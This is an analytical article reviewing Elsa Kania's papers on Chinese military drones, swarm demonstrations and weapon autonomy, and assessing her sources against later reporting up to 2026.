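# Elsa Kania on Chinese Military Drones and Swarm Intelligence

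## What did Kania write about Chinese military drones, and from what sources?

Elsa B. Kania is an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. Between 2016 and 2020 she wrote a series of papers on the PLA's flying drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), and on Chinese research into swarms, groups of drones that coordinate by exchanging information. She used open sources, most of them in Chinese. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists her on its profile page, *Elsa B. Kania*, as an adjunct senior fellow in its technology and national security programme, and dates her Harvard doctorate to autumn 2025.

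Most of what Kania wrote about drones is in six texts. They are easier to follow in chronological order, because over those four years her focus moved from the people who operate drones towards the software that might one day replace some of them.

### The papers, 2016 to 2020

Kania was about to graduate from Harvard College when her first paper on Chinese military drones came out in May 2016. She and Kenneth Allen (2016) published *The Human and Organizational Dimensions of the PLA's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems* in the Jamestown Foundation's periodical *China Brief*. Allen was a retired US Air Force officer who had served as assistant air attaché in China. They wrote that analysts had concentrated on the aircraft and paid less attention to operators, technicians and units. They therefore looked for PLA academies with drone programmes, and found eight.

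In February 2017 Kania, then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In her testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Kania (2017) described the PLA's drones service by service and then discussed artificial intelligence in swarms, missiles and command posts. She asked Congress to support closer monitoring of the PLA's work and to keep funding American research in the same fields.

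That July she wrote about swarms alone in *Swarms at War*, again for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. In November Kania (2017) published *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report on the PLA and artificial intelligence. Paul Scharre of CNAS called it a "must-read", but he directed the programme in which she held her fellowship, so his praise is not an outside review.

In August 2018 the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research body of the US Department of the Air Force, published Kania's *The PLA's Unmanned Aerial Systems*. CASI wanted a common baseline against which analysts could later measure how fast the Chinese drone force had grown. FlightGlobal reported on a later CASI study of PLA drones by Caroline Tirk and Eli Tirk.

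The Brookings Institution published the last of the six, Kania (2020), *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, in April 2020. It covers weapons that Chinese sources describe or advertise as autonomous. Gady (2020), in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, listed her posts by then at CNAS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an Australian institute. This paper, too, had a policy purpose. The summary on its Brookings page, *AI weapons in China's military innovation*, ends with a call for the United States to monitor the trend and reduce its risks, including Chinese arms sales that spread such weapons to other states and to armed groups.

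Kania wrote all of these papers with Washington readers in mind, and that affected what she emphasised. In both the testimony and *Swarms at War*, she returned more than once to American aircraft carriers as the target.

In her testimony, Kania pointed readers to three earlier surveys: one by Ian Easton and Russell Hsiao for the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank, in March 2013; one by the Commission's own staff in June 2013; and one by Michael Chase and colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 2015. All three predate the swarm tests of November 2016, so her most obvious addition was swarming and the artificial intelligence behind it. The 2016 article added schools, training manuals and career tracks. More had already been written about organisation than that article might suggest (Easton and Hsiao had "Organizational Capacities" in their subtitle), and Kania relied on their 2013 paper when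 she said that particular missile bases may have drones. That paper was written before the PLA's big reorganisation, and she said openly that she could not yet confirm where some units had ended up.

### What the terms mean

The word "drone" covers machines that work in very different ways. The GJ-1, an armed aircraft roughly comparable to the American Predator, is flown by a pilot on the ground. *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army*, which Kania wrote for The Strategy Bridge in December 2017, describes one such pilot, Li Hao, who moved to drones in 2010 when he could no longer fly conventional air force aircraft. In 2014 he piloted a GJ-1 in a live-fire strike during a joint exercise. He sent commands to the aircraft and received its sensor data over a data link, which is a radio or satellite connection. An enemy who jams that link cuts the pilot off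 from the aircraft.

A drone light show needs no pilots or in-flight decisions because software computes each drone's path before take-off, so it is a scripted formation however many drones take part. The flight of 1,000 drones by a private company in Guangzhou in February 2017 was probably also scripted, since neither of Kania's accounts mentions any communication between the drones. When she testified that month, she called the event a demonstration of swarming techniques. By July she was more cautious, writing in the Jamestown Foundation article that its actual sophistication and any link to the military were unclear.

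In a swarm, the drones must respond to one another. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, said its 67 small fixed-wing drones did this in November 2016, over a network with no central node. Someone watching in person or on film would struggle to tell a real swarm from a scripted flight, because the difference lies in what the drones transmit and compute. Chinese writers use at least two terms for the underlying methods, 集群智能 and 群体智能. Kania translated both as "swarm intelligence" and noted that people seemed to use them more or less interchangeably.

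Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it describes particular tasks more than whole machines. A drone may navigate without human input but still need a person to choose the target. So visitors learn very little from the word "autonomous" on a company's display stand unless they know which task the company means.

Kania also objected to the word "unmanned". In her Strategy Bridge essay, she noted that large drones often need more people to operate them than a typical crewed aircraft does, and argued that the word encourages analysts to forget those people. "Uninhabited" avoids this because it describes only the aircraft, a distinction she credited to Scharre. She continued to use "UAV" and "unmanned", including in the title of the 2018 report, but the objection changed how she judged the PLA. If people do the flying, a count of airframes overstates the strength of any force that has not trained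 its operators.

The Chinese word *wuren* (无人), which means "without people", has the same defect to a greater degree. It is the first word of a slogan that Kania quoted in both 2017 papers, 无人、无形、无声, or "without people, without form, without sound". In February she translated this as "unmanned, intangible, silent" warfare, and in July she changed "intangible" to "invisible". She took the slogan from the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, which predicted that intelligent unmanned systems would become more prominent on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The slogan is a forecast about future warfare, and it predates CETC's test by three years.

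"Intelligentization" (智能化) is the PLA's name for the next stage of its modernisation, in which it builds artificial intelligence into weapons, command and operations. The previous stage, "informatization", was about networks, sensors and computers. Intelligentization covers more than drones. In one of Kania's best examples, the PLA's Joint Staff Department published a commentary in August 2016 on AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten a human champion at Go. The staff officers took the result as proof that such software could help commanders plan and decide, and they wanted a joint command system that would use it. Kania knew that "smart" was a possible translation, but she kept the clumsier word partly so that English readers would hear the parallel with "informatization".

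The last term, military-civil fusion (军民融合), is China's national policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military use. In late 2016 a Beijing university and a private technology company set up an institute for intelligent equipment, with support from naval, army and missile-force organisations. The policy gives outside analysts more to read, because civilian partners publish more than soldiers do. But when a university publishes work on drone coordination, analysts can neither assume nor rule out a military customer.

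### Where the evidence came from

In the first footnote of her testimony, Kania told the Commission that she had relied on open sources and warned of the "unknown veracity and the likely limitations of the available information". She used at least six kinds of source, and the warning matters more for some than for others.

Kania took most of her names and dates from state and military newspapers. These are decent evidence that an event took place and that officials wanted it noticed, but poor evidence of quality, because the articles are mostly praise. For example, she repeatedly mentions Ju Xiaocheng, a sergeant whom PLA media call the "golden launcher" for a perfect record of drone launches, which nobody outside the PLA can check. The articles are more useful when they include something unflattering. A profile of Major Li Changyong, who commanded a drone battalion, includes the admission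 that instruction had often been "reliant on a single person's experience", and that Li had to write the operating rules himself. Propagandists have little reason to invent such shortcomings, but Kania noticed that PLA media had told the same story about several other units, in which an officer finds a gap and fills it through personal initiative. The gaps may really have been common, but this may also just be how the PLA writes about model officers, and the articles alone aren't enough to tell.

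Company statements deserve more suspicion because companies have products to sell. Kania reported CETC's claim that its new data link could carry up to 300 megabits per second and would resist jamming better than its predecessors, but added that it was difficult to evaluate how well Chinese drones could withstand electronic attack. Engineers at the missile maker CASIC had described cruise missiles with the ability to learn, and she wrote more bluntly that it was "infeasible to verify these claims". Air show displays call for similar caution. A model of a supersonic stealth drone called Dark Sword appeared at a 2007 show, and ten years later Kania could find no credible information about the drone's status.

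PLA textbooks and dictionaries are authoritative about doctrine. An analyst can learn from them what officers study and what the institution expects, but not what a given battalion can do on a given day. They also have to be translated, and one translation in Kania's papers contains a small slip that matters. Both 2017 papers quote the entry for "intelligent weapon" on page 660 of the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms. In the testimony, such a weapon uses artificial intelligence to pursue and destroy targets "automated-ly", and Kania printed the Chinese word, 自动, which ordinarily means "automatic". In the Jamestown Foundation article, published five months later in July, the adverb became "autonomously". Chinese has a separate word for autonomous, 自主, which Kania gave in the Brookings paper. A homing missile is automatic, but people disagree about whether it is autonomous, so a reader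 who has only the July version will think the dictionary's definition was stronger than it was.

To identify who was working on swarms, Kania searched Google's patent collection for Chinese phrases such as "UAV bee swarm" and listed the institutions that came up. She found six in February and seven in July, when Harbin Engineering University joined the list. She said that the July list was probably not comprehensive. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. But an institution can hold a patent without having flown what it describes, and the search will not find secret work.

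The funding notices are probably Kania's best evidence. In August 2016 the Equipment Development Department, which handles the PLA's weapons research and purchasing, issued guidelines for early-stage research. The topics included self-organising networks for "bee swarm" drones, positioning within the swarm, and protection against jamming. The PLA was telling its own suppliers what it would fund, so it had less reason to show off than a newspaper has. The guidelines are also evidence against the more excited readings of the airshow news, because a military that funds early research into how swarm drones can communicate under jamming has presumably not solved the problem yet.

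Kania used imagery second-hand. She cited a May 2016 Fox News report, based on satellite pictures, for the presence of a BZK-005 reconnaissance drone on Woody Island in the South China Sea. Such pictures can show where an aircraft was on a given date, which most of her sources could not do, but not how often it flew or how good its sensors were. Other photographs, which seemed to show the long-range Soar Dragon drone near China's aircraft carrier, had led to speculation that it would fly from carriers. Kania reported this and called it speculation.

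She was usually careful about such labels. When she mentioned that Soar Dragon might guide anti-ship ballistic missiles, she said the idea came from online rumours and from Russian reports that Chinese media had then repeated. This warning is useful because readers can easily mistake a claim that one country's press has repeated from another's for two independent confirmations.

Kania's weakest inference concerns Chinese research on using drones to guide missiles against ships. Researchers published papers on this around 2010 and then published fewer, which she suggested in a footnote "could be an indication of a transition from conceptualization to actualization". The researchers could also have lost interest, lost their funding, or hit a problem they could not solve. And if both many papers and few papers count as signs of progress, no publication record could ever be evidence against it.

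Kania's papers contain many caveats, mostly well placed, but she tends to go on to use the evidence she has just questioned. She called information on drones under development "limited and often dubious", then surveyed those drones. She could not verify the claims about intelligent missiles but found it plausible that Chinese industry had made at least initial progress. Elsewhere in the same testimony, she wrote of "unexpected breakthroughs" in swarming, based on airshow announcements and the press coverage around them.

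## What did the record-setting swarm demonstrations show?

The swarming breakthroughs Kania described to Congress in February 2017 consisted mainly of one flight of 67 small drones by CETC. In July, her *Swarms at War* discussed that flight and two more displays, a light show of 1,000 drones over Guangzhou and a second CETC flight of 119. CETC's two flights are decent evidence that the company could launch many small fixed-wing aircraft and keep them in formation. They provide very little evidence about how the drones would perform in combat, because nobody is reported to have jammed them, shot at them or hidden from them.

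### The three displays

CETC revealed the 67-drone flight on 1 November 2016, in time for the Zhuhai air show. Kania noted in her Jamestown Foundation article that CETC's partners were Tsinghua University and the company Posong Technology. CETC claimed that the drones controlled themselves as a group. Kania's sources were CETC's own announcement, a military news site and a post on Weibo, the Chinese social network. Popular Science's *China’s New Fleet Of Drones*, which describes CETC's video, puts the swarm at "at least a couple dozen drones", so the figure of 67 depends on CETC's own claim.

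In the video, the drones flew in formation, broke into improvised patterns and searched an area. They carried no weapons. The ending, in which they find a missile launcher in a city and dive into it, was computer animation. Kania told her readers this, but she also wrote that the sequence "showed the swarm formation in action", which overstates what an animation can demonstrate.

The Guangzhou display was a Lantern Festival show, though Kania called it an air show in both texts. EHang (2017), the drone company that staged it, described 1,000 drones drawing a map of China and the company's logo beside the Canton Tower on the night of 11 February, with a symphony orchestra. The display was effectively a scripted formation. A single computer on the ground controlled all the drones, and each had its own link to the ground station. EHang did not mention any links between drones. Its staff had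 rehearsed the 15-minute programme over a couple of thousand drone flights.

The mistake about the air show seems to have come from the press. Kania cited a *Global Times* report of 14 February. Business Standard's *China plans to put drone swarming technique for military use*, which retells that report, mentions the same "Guangzhou air show" and cites an unnamed expert who connected the display with swarming. Kania testified nine days after the *Global Times* report and presented the show, straight after CETC's flight, as a record in swarming. In July she improved on this by questioning the show's sophistication and military links, but she still discussed it under a heading about Chinese breakthroughs in swarm intelligence.

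Other analysts read too much into these shows as well. An article on the China Aerospace Studies Institute's website describes a later EHang show in which any drone that could not reach its "programmed position" landed automatically. The writers found this "particularly intriguing" and took it as a hint that the swarm could repair itself. The automatic landing sounds more like a safety feature, and EHang had listed an automatic return system among its safety measures in Guangzhou.

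CETC announced the 119-drone flight on 10 June 2017. The state news agency's text, in China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017), mentions little beyond catapult take-offs and formations. Writing for the *Global Times* group's Chinese site, 魏 and 马 (2017), in *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国*, reported that the drones took off in quick succession, assembled in the air, divided into groups for several targets and carried out an encirclement. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* for the *Financial Times*, wrote that huge rubber bands flung the drones up one at a time over "unidentified mountains". Feng dated the demonstration to 11 June, but that must be the date of the news, since CETC had announced its success the day before. None of these accounts gives the place or actual date of the flight, and none mentions jamming, lost drones or any target being hit.

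The project's leader, Zhao Yanjie, admitted to some failures. In *电科集团专家详解编队* (2017), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily* (人民日报), he recalled that early drones had lost control and fallen into valleys and reservoirs, and that colleagues had risked their lives to retrieve them for their data. Chinese state media often tell stories of hardship overcome, as Kania had found with drone officers, but Zhao's account still suggests that the team spent a good deal of time flying real aircraft.

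Comments by Fu Qianshao, an air force expert whom 魏 and 马 interviewed, also support the view that CETC's drones did more than follow scripts. Fu pointed out that quadcopters can hover, so a programmer can set each one's path in advance without the drones needing to communicate. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, and without its neighbours' positions and headings it may hit them. Fu concluded that such drones must be able to communicate. His argument makes CETC's claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a planner could in principle also give 119 aircraft separate paths and heights before take-off, and CETC published no record of what the drones sent one another.

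### Did China answer American tests with bigger numbers?

Kania suggested that the high-profile Chinese tests had "seemingly deliberately followed U.S. tests" with larger ones. Checking this requires distinguishing when each group of drones flew from when outsiders learned of the flight.

According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), a team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 drones in two groups of 25 on 27 August 2015. Two operators managed all 50. The drones exchanged information over wireless links and did some basic leader-following.

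In the other American demonstration, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix, tiny drones that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had first designed. The test took place in October 2016, on the 25th according to the naval aviation command, NAVAIR. When the Department of Defense announced the test in January 2017, William Roper, who directed its Strategic Capabilities Office, said that the drones were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals", that they had no leader, and that the group could adapt when drones joined or left.

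CETC later raised the record again, to 200 drones. Janes, the defence publisher, dates the trial to November 2017, and Yicai Global reported the record in May 2018.

| Who flew | Drones | Flight date | Disclosure date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School | 50 | 27 August 2015 | 31 August 2015 |
| Pentagon (Perdix) | 103 | 25 October 2016 | January 2017 |
| CETC and Tsinghua | 67 | Unknown, by 1 November 2016 | 1 November 2016 |
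| EHang (light show) | 1,000 | 11 February 2017 | 11 February 2017 |
| CETC | 119 | Unknown, by 10 June 2017 | 10 June 2017 |
| CETC | 200 | November 2017 | May 2018 |

The swarms of 103 and 119 drones fit Kania's claim best. CETC disclosed its 119-drone flight five months after the Pentagon disclosed its 103-drone Perdix flight, and told the press that it had broken an American record. The earlier pair, swarms of 50 and 67, fits more loosely because more than a year passed between the two announcements.

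The Americans flew 103 Perdix drones a week before CETC announced its swarm of 67, but the Pentagon did not disclose the flight until two months after CETC's announcement. CETC's swarm cannot have been an answer to Perdix, because it was smaller and was announced before the American flight was public. Chinese reporters missed this because they went by the disclosure date. 魏 and 马 put the Perdix flight in January 2017, as did the state broadcaster CGTN. The record therefore seemed to change hands each time as it rose from 50 to 67, 103 and 119, a sequence that does not hold by flight date.

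The Guangzhou show doesn't fit the idea of a military contest either. EHang was trying to beat Intel, which had flown 500 drones in a show in Germany in 2016. When CETC flew 200 drones, it was beating its own previous total.

The two pairs that do fit may have been deliberate. Zhao spoke in the *People's Daily* of the pressure to overtake Europe and the United States in a short time, so there was a motive. But a team that is making progress will fly bigger groups anyway. The Naval Postgraduate School went from 30 drones to 50 in five weeks without a Chinese rival to chase. Kania was about right to write "seemingly", and the evidence supports a race for publicity better than it supports a plan to match particular American tests.

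### Who was ahead?

Kania declined to rank the two countries, writing in July 2017 that limited information made it difficult to compare American and Chinese advances. Ditter, of the research organisation CNA, judged in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) that China had "largely lagged" behind the leading military powers in uncrewed systems, particularly in swarm research. CNA wrote the study under a US Navy contract.

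Ditter's best evidence comes from a Chinese shipbuilding journal, whose contributors wrote that before 2021 Chinese research had aimed mainly at "large-scale formations and control", while the Americans had moved on to swarms for combat missions. If that is right, the record flights measured what Chinese engineers were concentrating on, and the Americans had stopped competing at it. American accounts are consistent with this. Once the Naval Postgraduate School team had reached 50 drones, it turned to improving what they could do. Defense Daily reported that the team later flew 10 foam gliders against 10 from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, with each side running its own algorithms and trying to get behind the other.

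CNA's verdict warrants caution. Ditter relied on Chinese writings, as Kania did, and used her 2018 report for a timeline. Chinese military researchers who want funding have a reason to say China is falling behind, and one article Ditter cites, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, calls for faster work because of the American threat. But Ditter also cites a 2023 article in a magazine sponsored by the arms maker NORINCO that called China's progress compared with America's "quite encouraging".

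Even so, the lag before 2021 seems real, because specialists were criticising their own side's work in detail. Kania was right not to conclude from the records that China was ahead. Her phrase "considerable progress" in the same article was harder to justify from the flights alone.

### Why the count is a weak measure

A higher drone count has some significance when the drones exchange data with each other. If every drone communicates with every other, n drones form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 67 drones form 2,211 pairs and 119 form 7,021. Real networks avoid most of that traffic by linking each drone to only a few neighbours, but coordination still gets harder as the group grows. Adding drones to a light show barely makes coordination harder, because each new drone adds only one link, to the ground.

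Swarms of the same size can therefore be very different achievements. In February 2026, EHang flew 22,580 drones over Hefei from one computer (DroneXL, 2026). That is more than a hundred times as many as CETC's 200, but the flight didn't show whether a swarm could find a missile launcher.

A more useful test would start by checking whether the drones communicate. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* gives the example of an attack on two Russian bases in Syria by 13 crude drones that arrived together. The drones flew in a loose formation, though some Western outlets called it the first swarm attack. To distinguish a swarm from a formation, testers could log the messages between drones, then cut the links and see whether the behaviour changes.

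They could then remove drones in mid-flight and time how long the others take to share out the abandoned tasks. Fu described a similar requirement in 2017, when he told Wei and Ma that a usable swarm must regroup after gaining or losing members and complete its mission with as few losses as possible. Testers should also increase jamming in measured steps until the group fails. A mixed group of scouts, jammers and attack drones, for example, would be harder to coordinate than identical aircraft. The drones should have to find targets among decoys without being given the targets' position or appearance beforehand, so that testers can count wrong choices as well as hits.

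### What Chinese teams have shown since

By these standards, the Atlas system, which Chinese state television showed on 25 March 2026, is a better demonstration than any of the record-setting ones. It consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) reports that one launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and one command vehicle can control up to 96. The launcher releases a drone every three seconds, so launching all 48 takes almost two and a half minutes.

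The operators set out three targets that looked much alike, and the drones identified the command vehicle and hit it. In 2016, CETC had relied on animation to show this step. However, the test used stationary targets on the team's own range, and the report doesn't give the number of drones in the strike or mention any failed attempts. It doesn't mention jamming either, although a claim about jamming accompanied a separate Chinese test with 200 drones in January 2026.

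The launcher is less new than the broadcast may suggest. Ditter describes a CETC test, covered in a 2020 Chinese report, in which a vehicle also launched 48 drones, and a 2021 test with a launcher for up to 200. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a PLA air force professor, called the 2021 test a very important step towards a "true swarm", so he evidently did not think the PLA had one yet, four years after the 119-drone demonstration.

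The latest record was set underwater, in an attempt on 29 August, according to the *Shaanxi Daily* report *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (马, 2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University and a company in Xi'an ran 116 small submersibles at once for 34 minutes in the university's outdoor swimming pool. The university was on Kania's 2017 list of institutions working on swarms. The submersibles covered just over 500 metres, or about 15 metres a minute.

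The newspaper called this a breakthrough for real combat, but a test in a pool doesn't support that claim. The way the vehicles kept formation is more interesting than their number. Radio and satellite navigation don't work underwater, so they used cameras, which left no radio link for an enemy to jam. But cameras that work in a swimming pool may see very little in a murky harbour, and the sea also has currents.

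### CETC's own assessment

In September 2026 CETC, which had set most of the fixed-wing records, published an article criticising such demonstrations. Liang (2026) summarised it for the *Global Times* in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC's institute for intelligent technology wrote that people are easily impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together", but that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. It proposed five criteria and rated Chinese swarms on each.

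| Criterion | What CETC calls mature or achieved | What CETC calls unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Groups of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed groups across air, land and sea where an enemy denies communications |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their sensor data to find targets and see through camouflage | Small targets against a cluttered background |
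| Planning and decisions | Large fixed-wing groups change formation, plan paths and reassign tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
| Carrying out missions | The full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea systems and between services |
| Learning | Drones improve through training and accumulated experience | Learning fully on their own during operations |

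CETC makes swarms, and Liang's summary contains no test results, so the middle column is a supplier's description of its own field. The admissions in the right-hand column are more credible because CETC gains little by inventing them, although they do help a company that wants more research money. They also match the gaps in the public demonstrations, which have mostly used one kind of drone and no live opponent.

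CETC complained of overlapping projects, redundant development and too much attention to hype over results. It asked for common standards and more realistic drills. It also listed jamming resistance and autonomous coordination among areas still needing research breakthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that swarms of identical drones already recover from electromagnetic interference by themselves, though they may recover only from the interference CETC has tried so far.

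## How autonomous did she judge these systems to be?

Kania thought the autonomy of Chinese military drones was limited. In February 2017 she told Congress that outsiders could not readily determine how "intelligent" the PLA's systems were, but that their intelligence was probably "relatively limited for the time being". In April 2020 she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon. These judgements are easy to miss because the same papers describe what Chinese officers wanted and what Chinese laboratories were researching, and both sound more advanced than the drones in service.

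### Two definitions

The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon, in Kania's 2020 translation, as one that "utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". She had translated the adverb as "autonomously" in July 2017 but returned to "automatically" in the 2020 version. According to the dictionary, such a weapon often includes systems that collect information, store knowledge, assist decisions and carry out the mission.

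Kania contrasted Chinese usage with the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The American definition depends on what a person must still do after activation, whereas the Chinese one depends on the technology inside the weapon. A missile that uses a neural network to recognise ships, but waits for an officer to choose one, could therefore be an AI weapon in the PLA's sense without being autonomous in the American sense. Under the American definition, a weapon that follows a fixed rule and contains no AI can be autonomous.

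PLA writers mostly discussed "intelligentized" weapons, and used the term "autonomous weapons" more when writing about the international debate. Kania called this difference in vocabulary "subtle but potentially significant". She knew of no Chinese counterpart to the American directive, which also regulates how the US military develops and uses autonomous weapons.

### What the PLA wanted and what it funded

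The clearest evidence of ambition comes from China's top leaders. In July 2017 a national AI plan called for AI in command decisions, wargaming and equipment, and that autumn Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Neither specified how autonomous drones should be. Kania noted that, as of April 2020, the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, had not published an AI strategy.

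In 2016, a missile designer at CASIC promised cruise missiles with "a very high level of AI and autonomy". But the designer also said that commanders would be able to control the missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight, so people would still be in charge. The remarks appeared in English in China Daily, which suggested to Kania that they were meant for a Western audience.

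The research had gone beyond aspiration, but it covered several different problems. Kania's Jamestown Foundation article summarised the PLA's 2016 funding guidelines, which included self-organising swarm networks, protection against jamming, and target identification by deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. For target identification, the guidelines specified "large-scale remote sensing data", which usually means images and other readings from satellites and aircraft. The work may therefore have been for an intelligence office that wanted to sort such data faster, rather than for a weapon that selects its own targets. Recognising a missile launcher in a few seconds from a small drone's own camera is a different and probably harder problem.

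A defence laboratory fund supported more work in 2017. One project used deep learning to plan tasks for swarms. Another, at Harbin Engineering University, aimed to help unmanned vehicles adapt to complicated conditions at sea, and Beihang University worked on cooperation between crewed aircraft and drones. Kania did not mention a decision to attack when she listed these projects.

One CASIC institute began researching the use of deep learning to recognise targets in 2015, and a year later it ran a competition in which companies and universities classified radar targets. Kania pointed out that automatic target recognition predates the recent concern about autonomous weapons. Better target recognition can make a missile more accurate without changing who picks the target.

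### The jamming argument

In her 2017 testimony, Kania suggested that jamming might push the PLA towards autonomy faster than the United States. She began with the range of the CH-4, an armed drone made by the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Operators had mostly flown it over a line-of-sight radio link that reached 250 km at most, but by the summer of 2016 they could control it by satellite at up to 1,000 km.

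A line-of-sight link fails when the curve of the Earth blocks it. If the ground antenna is low and the drone flies at *h* metres, the radio horizon is about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres away. A drone therefore has to fly at about 3,700 metres to stay in contact at 250 km. At 1,000 km it would have to fly at 59 km, far higher than such drones can, so it needs a relay.

An enemy can jam or hack the satellite link. Kania gave no figures, but distance favours the jammer. A geostationary communications satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a jammer 20 km from the drone is 1,800 times closer. Because signals weaken with the square of distance, the jammer's signal would be about 3.2 million times stronger at the drone than the satellite's at the same transmitted power. A dish antenna on the drone, pointed at the satellite, offsets some of that advantage.

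The PLA expected to fight amid this kind of interference. It also had reason to know how well jamming works, since the American press reported in 2015 that it had jammed US Global Hawk surveillance drones over the South China Sea. Kania reasoned that the PLA might therefore rely less on satellite control than the Americans did and try to build drones that needed fewer instructions. She said only that this was "possible" and that the PLA's growing interest in "intelligent" unmanned systems "may indicate" it.

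The argument is sound for autonomous flight but much weaker for autonomous attack. A drone that loses its link can fly home, land, or continue along its planned route taking photographs. The GJ-1's designer said the aircraft could land by itself when something unexpected happened. Jamming would lead to autonomous attack only if commanders preferred an unapproved strike to a failed mission, and Kania offered no evidence that they did.

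The PLA could also try to fix the link, and Kania reported that it was doing so. CETC had its new data link, and in March 2016 the navy sought research on protecting drones from interference. The CH-4 is also an awkward example, because she reported no evidence that any part of the PLA had acquired it. Its makers had exported it, and foreign buyers may have wanted the extra range for reasons unrelated to Chinese doctrine.

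By 2020 Kania expected Chinese leaders, who prize centralised control of the military, to be reluctant to hand control to individual officers, "let alone machines". She found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions. In the near term she expected it to keep a human "in the loop", approving each attack, or at least "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. She thought the human in the loop for nuclear weapons would almost certainly be Xi.

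Officers are still arguing about this. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in the PLA's newspaper complained that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and cited Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. American analysts doubted that the Party would let officers decide. Kania's inference from Party control is plausible, since a Party that distrusts its officers may trust drones even less. But it might instead prefer software, because leaders can set its rules in advance and it has no political ambitions.

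### Two claims from 2026

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) places the broadcast amid several weeks of PLA publicity about drones and defences against them. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* account of the programme, reports that one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at once from several vehicles. Some would scout, some would jam or act as decoys, and others would attack.

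Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. According to Xiang, drones that had it could still plan their own paths and search an area together. This is very close to what Kania predicted, but Xiang's reported remarks cover only flying and searching, and do not say that a jammed drone would go on to choose a target and strike it.

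The footage supports a weaker claim than the commentary makes. It showed researchers following the live status of several drones on a screen, so at least one data link was working during filming. The reports don't specify the strength or frequencies of the interference, or whether it affected the operator's link, the links between drones, or satellite navigation. Interference with each of these poses a very different problem for a swarm.

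The ratio of 200 drones to one soldier is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because a script can steer the drones, as it did for EHang's 1,000 drones over Guangzhou. One person can't steer 200 aircraft, since even approving one action per drone, at five seconds each, would take almost 17 minutes. To judge the swarm's autonomy, an outsider would need to know which decisions the soldier still made, particularly whether a strike needed approval.

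CETC makes a bolder claim for its own 96-drone system. Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes engineers in a state media video who said that the drones can still complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and that they work "entirely on their own without human controls".

"Zero signal" could mean that the drones have lost contact only with their operator, or that they have also lost contact with each other. The first is believable, because the drones can still communicate at short range. If two drones are 200 metres apart and a jammer with similar antennas is 20 km away, the jammer needs about 10,000 times a drone's transmitting power just to match its signal. If the drones can't communicate with each other either, they must track one another with cameras or follow a plan made before take-off. The first reading is safer, because CETC itself describes a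 swarm as "centered on collaborative node interaction", according to Liang, and its September 2026 article, the one with the five criteria, listed mixed groups without communications as an unsolved problem.

Similar claims from China's civilian drone sector lend CETC's very little credibility, since those companies also have products to sell. Hosford, who thought they lent it some, gives one more useful example. A small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits a ten-inch quadcopter. The advertisement doesn't establish that the module works, but it shows that suppliers now offer this function for small, ordinary airframes.

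The public film of CETC's Atlas system can't establish how autonomous the system is. The listing for CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes a 79-second clip, unavailable to users in mainland China, that includes the launches and an operator. Kania warned in 2020 that Chinese disclosures might be signals to foreigners, or even misdirection, and that caution applies to a short clip for audiences abroad.

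### What was already in service

Kania wrote in 2020 that there was no direct evidence of a fielded "AI weapon", but that several existing systems were comparable in function. The PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. It had reportedly done something similar with old fighter jets, perhaps to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences in an invasion. It had also used an undersea glider in exercises in the South China Sea in 2018.

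She could not say how autonomous these machines were, because autonomy "cannot be readily assessed by appearance alone". An old jet with a remote pilot looks the same as one that flies itself, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. She thought the PLA's capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources reveal. Her conclusion was about the public evidence, and she did not claim that the PLA had no autonomous weapons.

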